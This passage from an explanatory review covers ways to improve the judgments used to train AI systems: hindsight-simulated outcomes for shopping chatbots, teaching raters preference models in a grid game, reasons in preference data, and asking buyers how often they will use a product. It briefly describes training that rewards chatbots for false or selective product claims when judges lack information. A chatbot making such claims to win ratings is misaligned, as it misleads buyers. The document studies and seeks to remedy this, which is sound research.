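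Participants used an imaginary shop and were assigned a requirement, and typically finished in about five minutes. Hindsight meant learning whether that requirement was met, without the experience of owning a product such as a television. The chatbots' replies were written in advance, so each group of ten people in a scenario saw replies from the same small set. This makes the evidence less varied than 200 separate conversations would be, though the hindsight chatbot did consistently better across the ten scenarios.

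Training and testing also used much the same criterion, whether the purchase met the requirement. Tests of other behaviour give some sign that the benefit extended beyond this criterion. On one set of tests for made-up facts, the original Llama 3 averaged 0.44, the version trained on immediate ratings 0.43 and the hindsight version 0.50.

### When the simulation is wrong

The results with the smaller simulator partly address the worry that simulated consequences may be false. The smaller simulator predicted outcomes less accurately, yet true utility fell only from 0.18 to 0.12. But shopping is an easy case, because the purchase either has the feature or lacks it. Simulating the consequences of the deposit advice would require information about the local deadline and how landlords respond to letters. Liang and colleagues expect long chains of cause and effect to need something more elaborate.

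A consistent bias would do more damage than random errors. If the simulator estimated a 60% chance of 8K for every television of one brand, training would reward the false claim for that brand each time, and more ratings would not help. The chatbot can't influence the simulator's estimates, but training can still reinforce claims that benefit from errors the simulator already makes.

The simulator also has to predict what people do. Liang and colleagues checked this in ten scenarios with 30 people each. The AI judge chose the same shop as the majority in all ten, and its actions matched people's 95% of the time. With only ten scenarios, the true rate of agreement with the majority could still be about 70%, and comparing the judge with the majority leaves out the people who disagreed. Agreement with people is also only limited reassurance, because studies cited by Chen and colleagues found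 that human and AI judges share several biases.

A simulated person can seem convincing until someone compares it with the real one. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) describes a method that makes this comparison routine. Several models simulate a user from a written description, and a judge compares the results with the user's actual conversation. The method then uses the mismatches to improve the description. A developer could check simulated tenants the same way before relying on their reactions.

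Even an accurate simulation can leave out important information. One customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and two models had them, one at $770 and the other at $950. The hindsight-trained chatbot mentioned only the $950 model, and the customer bought it. Learning that its racks were adjustable would not have revealed that the other model was $180 cheaper. The judge saw more of what happened later than before but still knew little about the alternatives. Liang and colleagues also tried showing the judge the full set of hindsight information, which solves this problem in a simulation but would rarely be possible with a real buyer.

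When an agent acts inside software, the software can report what happened, so there may be no need to simulate it. *Trajectory-Relative Hindsight Distillation for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example in which an agent in a simulated household takes an apple from a cabinet, and the program reports that it now holds the apple. The training method then scores the agent's original response again, this time taking the report into account. No person judges the response. The report in this example covers only the immediate result, so the scoring could still miss a mistake that shows up ten steps later.

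### Teaching people how to compare two paths

A judge can also have the necessary information but use it in a way that doesn't match the training program's assumptions. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, studied this with a simple video game. They taught people that a delivery vehicle loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its goal, then asked them to compare pairs of short paths.

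Suppose the vehicle starts six moves from the goal, where the best total it can still earn is 44. One three-move path heads straight for the goal. Another picks up two coins but ends seven moves away. A person could compare them in three ways, which the researchers call preference models:

- **Partial return** counts only the points earned on the path. The direct path scores −3 and the coin path −1, so the coin path wins.
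- **Regret** counts the points lost through decisions worse than the best available. The direct path loses none. The coin path loses 2, because the most the vehicle can now finish with is −1 + 43 = 42 instead of 44.
- **Change in expected return** adds the points earned to the value of the final position and subtracts the value of the starting position. The direct path scores −3 + 47 − 44 = 0 and the coin path −1 + 43 − 44 = −2.

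The last two always agree when the game involves no chance. They can differ when, for example, the vehicle sensibly enters a tunnel with a random exit and comes out further from the goal. The regret is zero because the decision was good, but the expected return has fallen. Most training methods assume that people use partial return, so a person who rewards the direct path for its good position will mislead a program that counts only the points on screen.

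The researchers tried to bring people's choices closer to whichever model the program assumed. Showing people each path's partial return or regret worked for both models (p < 0.01, about 40 people per group). This shows that people will use such figures, but a developer can calculate them only if they already know the reward that the training is meant to discover.

Teaching people to calculate the figures themselves also worked for both the partial return and regret models (p < 0.01), with ten people per group. In a new game with a spaceship, training in partial return still influenced participants' choices, but training in regret did not. Those who learned the harder regret calculation reported more trouble concentrating. They may also have had less room to change, since untrained people's choices already fitted the regret model fairly well.

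The easiest change was to the wording of the question. People asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved slightly towards partial return, compared with those asked "Which path do you prefer?" (p < 0.05). Asking which path reflected better decision-making had no significant effect. In a version with random tunnels, the researchers asked which path people would prefer "to start with", hoping to make them think about the vehicle's final position. The only significant shift was towards regret, which was not the intended model. Developers therefore have to test a new question, because they can't reliably predict its effect from its wording.

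Because everyone had learned the same scoring rules, the researchers could check whether the new choices led to better behaviour. They used the choices to learn a reward, then measured how well a vehicle that followed it performed under the true rules. Teaching people one of the models improved the results in three out of four comparisons. In the fourth, which taught partial return in the original game, people followed the instructions but the learned reward was worse. Rewording the question also helped in three out of four comparisons and had a mixed result in the other.

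The researchers judged these improvements from graphs, without a significance test. The p-values for people's choices treat several hundred choices from nine or ten people as independent observations, which may make the effects look more certain than they are. With real chatbot answers, nobody could confirm that a new question had changed only how people expressed their values and not the values themselves.

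Rewording the instructions may be less effective when an answer has many attractive features. Earlier work reviewed by Chen and colleagues found that people reward features other than the ones they were asked to judge. A rater told to consider only accuracy may still judge the longer answer more accurate.

Judges can also be asked for their reasons. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), adding reasons to the preference data improved an agent's success at its tasks. Three annotators who didn't know which version they were watching also preferred the agent trained with reasons more often, in 65% of comparisons instead of 33% at one training setting and 67% instead of 23% at another. But adding a mathematical penalty instead, which requires no reasons, brought the figures to 68% and 82%. Using both gave 67% and 80%, which was no better than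 the penalty alone.

People may also be unreliable at reporting their own choices. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), annotators failed to notice that researchers had swapped their preferences. The paper suggests asking people to state their criteria before they choose, which would at least stop them from inventing criteria to fit the choice.

### Asking buyers how often they will use a product

Shoppers who end up with feature fatigue may never have asked themselves how much they would use the extra features. Joseph Goodman and Caglar Irmak tested the effect of asking that question in five studies across four types of product. People who estimated their use before choosing tended to pick products with fewer features, according to *iPhone 5*, a news release from Goodman's university, WashU. They were also more satisfied afterwards, whether they had chosen a simple or a complex product.

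The last finding means that a shift to simpler products can't fully explain the extra satisfaction. Estimating use may have helped people find a product that suited them, or it may have given them more realistic expectations of the product they would have bought anyway. Satisfaction is still a rating, and telling these explanations apart would require a record of actual use.

In *Out of Sight, Out of Mind*, Mittelman, Gonçalves and Andrade (2020) asked 59 women leaving an everyday-clothing shop in Rio de Janeiro what they had considered before buying. Only 8% mentioned how often they would wear the item, although students had guessed that 43% would mention this.

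In an experiment with about 300 people, participants chose between a microwave and an ice-cream maker after answering questions about both. Of those asked about matters such as brand and quality, 56% chose the microwave. The share was 57% with an added question about price and 72% with an added question about frequency of use. Price was already on the screen, so asking about it made no difference. The question about use drew attention to something people cared about that wasn't on the screen.

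Another experiment supports this explanation. Asking people how often they would use a computer monitor raised their stated likelihood of buying it from 3.2 to 4.1 on an eight-point scale. When the description already promised "eye comfort every day", the question had no significant effect. The increase also shows that thinking about use doesn't always make people buy less.

In the last experiment, 272 business students in Buenos Aires estimated how many times a week they would use a reusable coffee cup. Two weeks later they made binding offers for it. Among students who had just seen a reminder about use, each extra estimated weekly use was associated with an offer about 3.70 pesos (25 US cents) higher. Without the reminder, the difference was 1.28 pesos, which was not significantly different from zero. Mittelman and colleagues did not follow the buyers to see whether they used the cups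 or were glad to have them.

A similar question for chatbot raters might be "What will this person do after reading the answer?" It could shift their attention from headings to the letter the tenant has to write, but it wouldn't tell them the legal deadline, and no experiment here tried it on raters.

### Comparing the remedies

The interventions change different parts of the judge's vantage point, and some give better evidence of real benefit than others.

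| Intervention | What it changes | Main cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated consequences | coverage | building and checking a simulator | more suitable purchases, with similar immediate ratings |
| Calculated scores on screen | coverage | the true reward must be known already | better performance in the game |
| Training judges | attention | teaching time and fatigue | better performance in three of four comparisons |
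| A reworded question | question asked | a trial to check its effect | better performance in three of four comparisons, mixed in one |
| Estimating use before choosing | attention | one extra question | different choices and higher reported satisfaction |

None of these experiments changes how long judges spend with what they are judging. Longer contact is the slowest remedy because each judgment takes weeks. In the month-long chatbot trial, it narrowed the advantage of warmth but also made people more attached to the warm versions.

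The simpler remedies work only if the judge already has the relevant knowledge or can work it out. People know roughly how often they make coffee, so a reminder is enough. But nobody can work out a television's resolution or a legal deadline by thinking harder about a false description of it. For the deposit question, a developer would need to give raters the law or show them an outcome. Following up a few hundred real tenants would take months, but the developer could use their results to check a simulator, which could then supply outcomes for the many answers that nobody has time to follow up.
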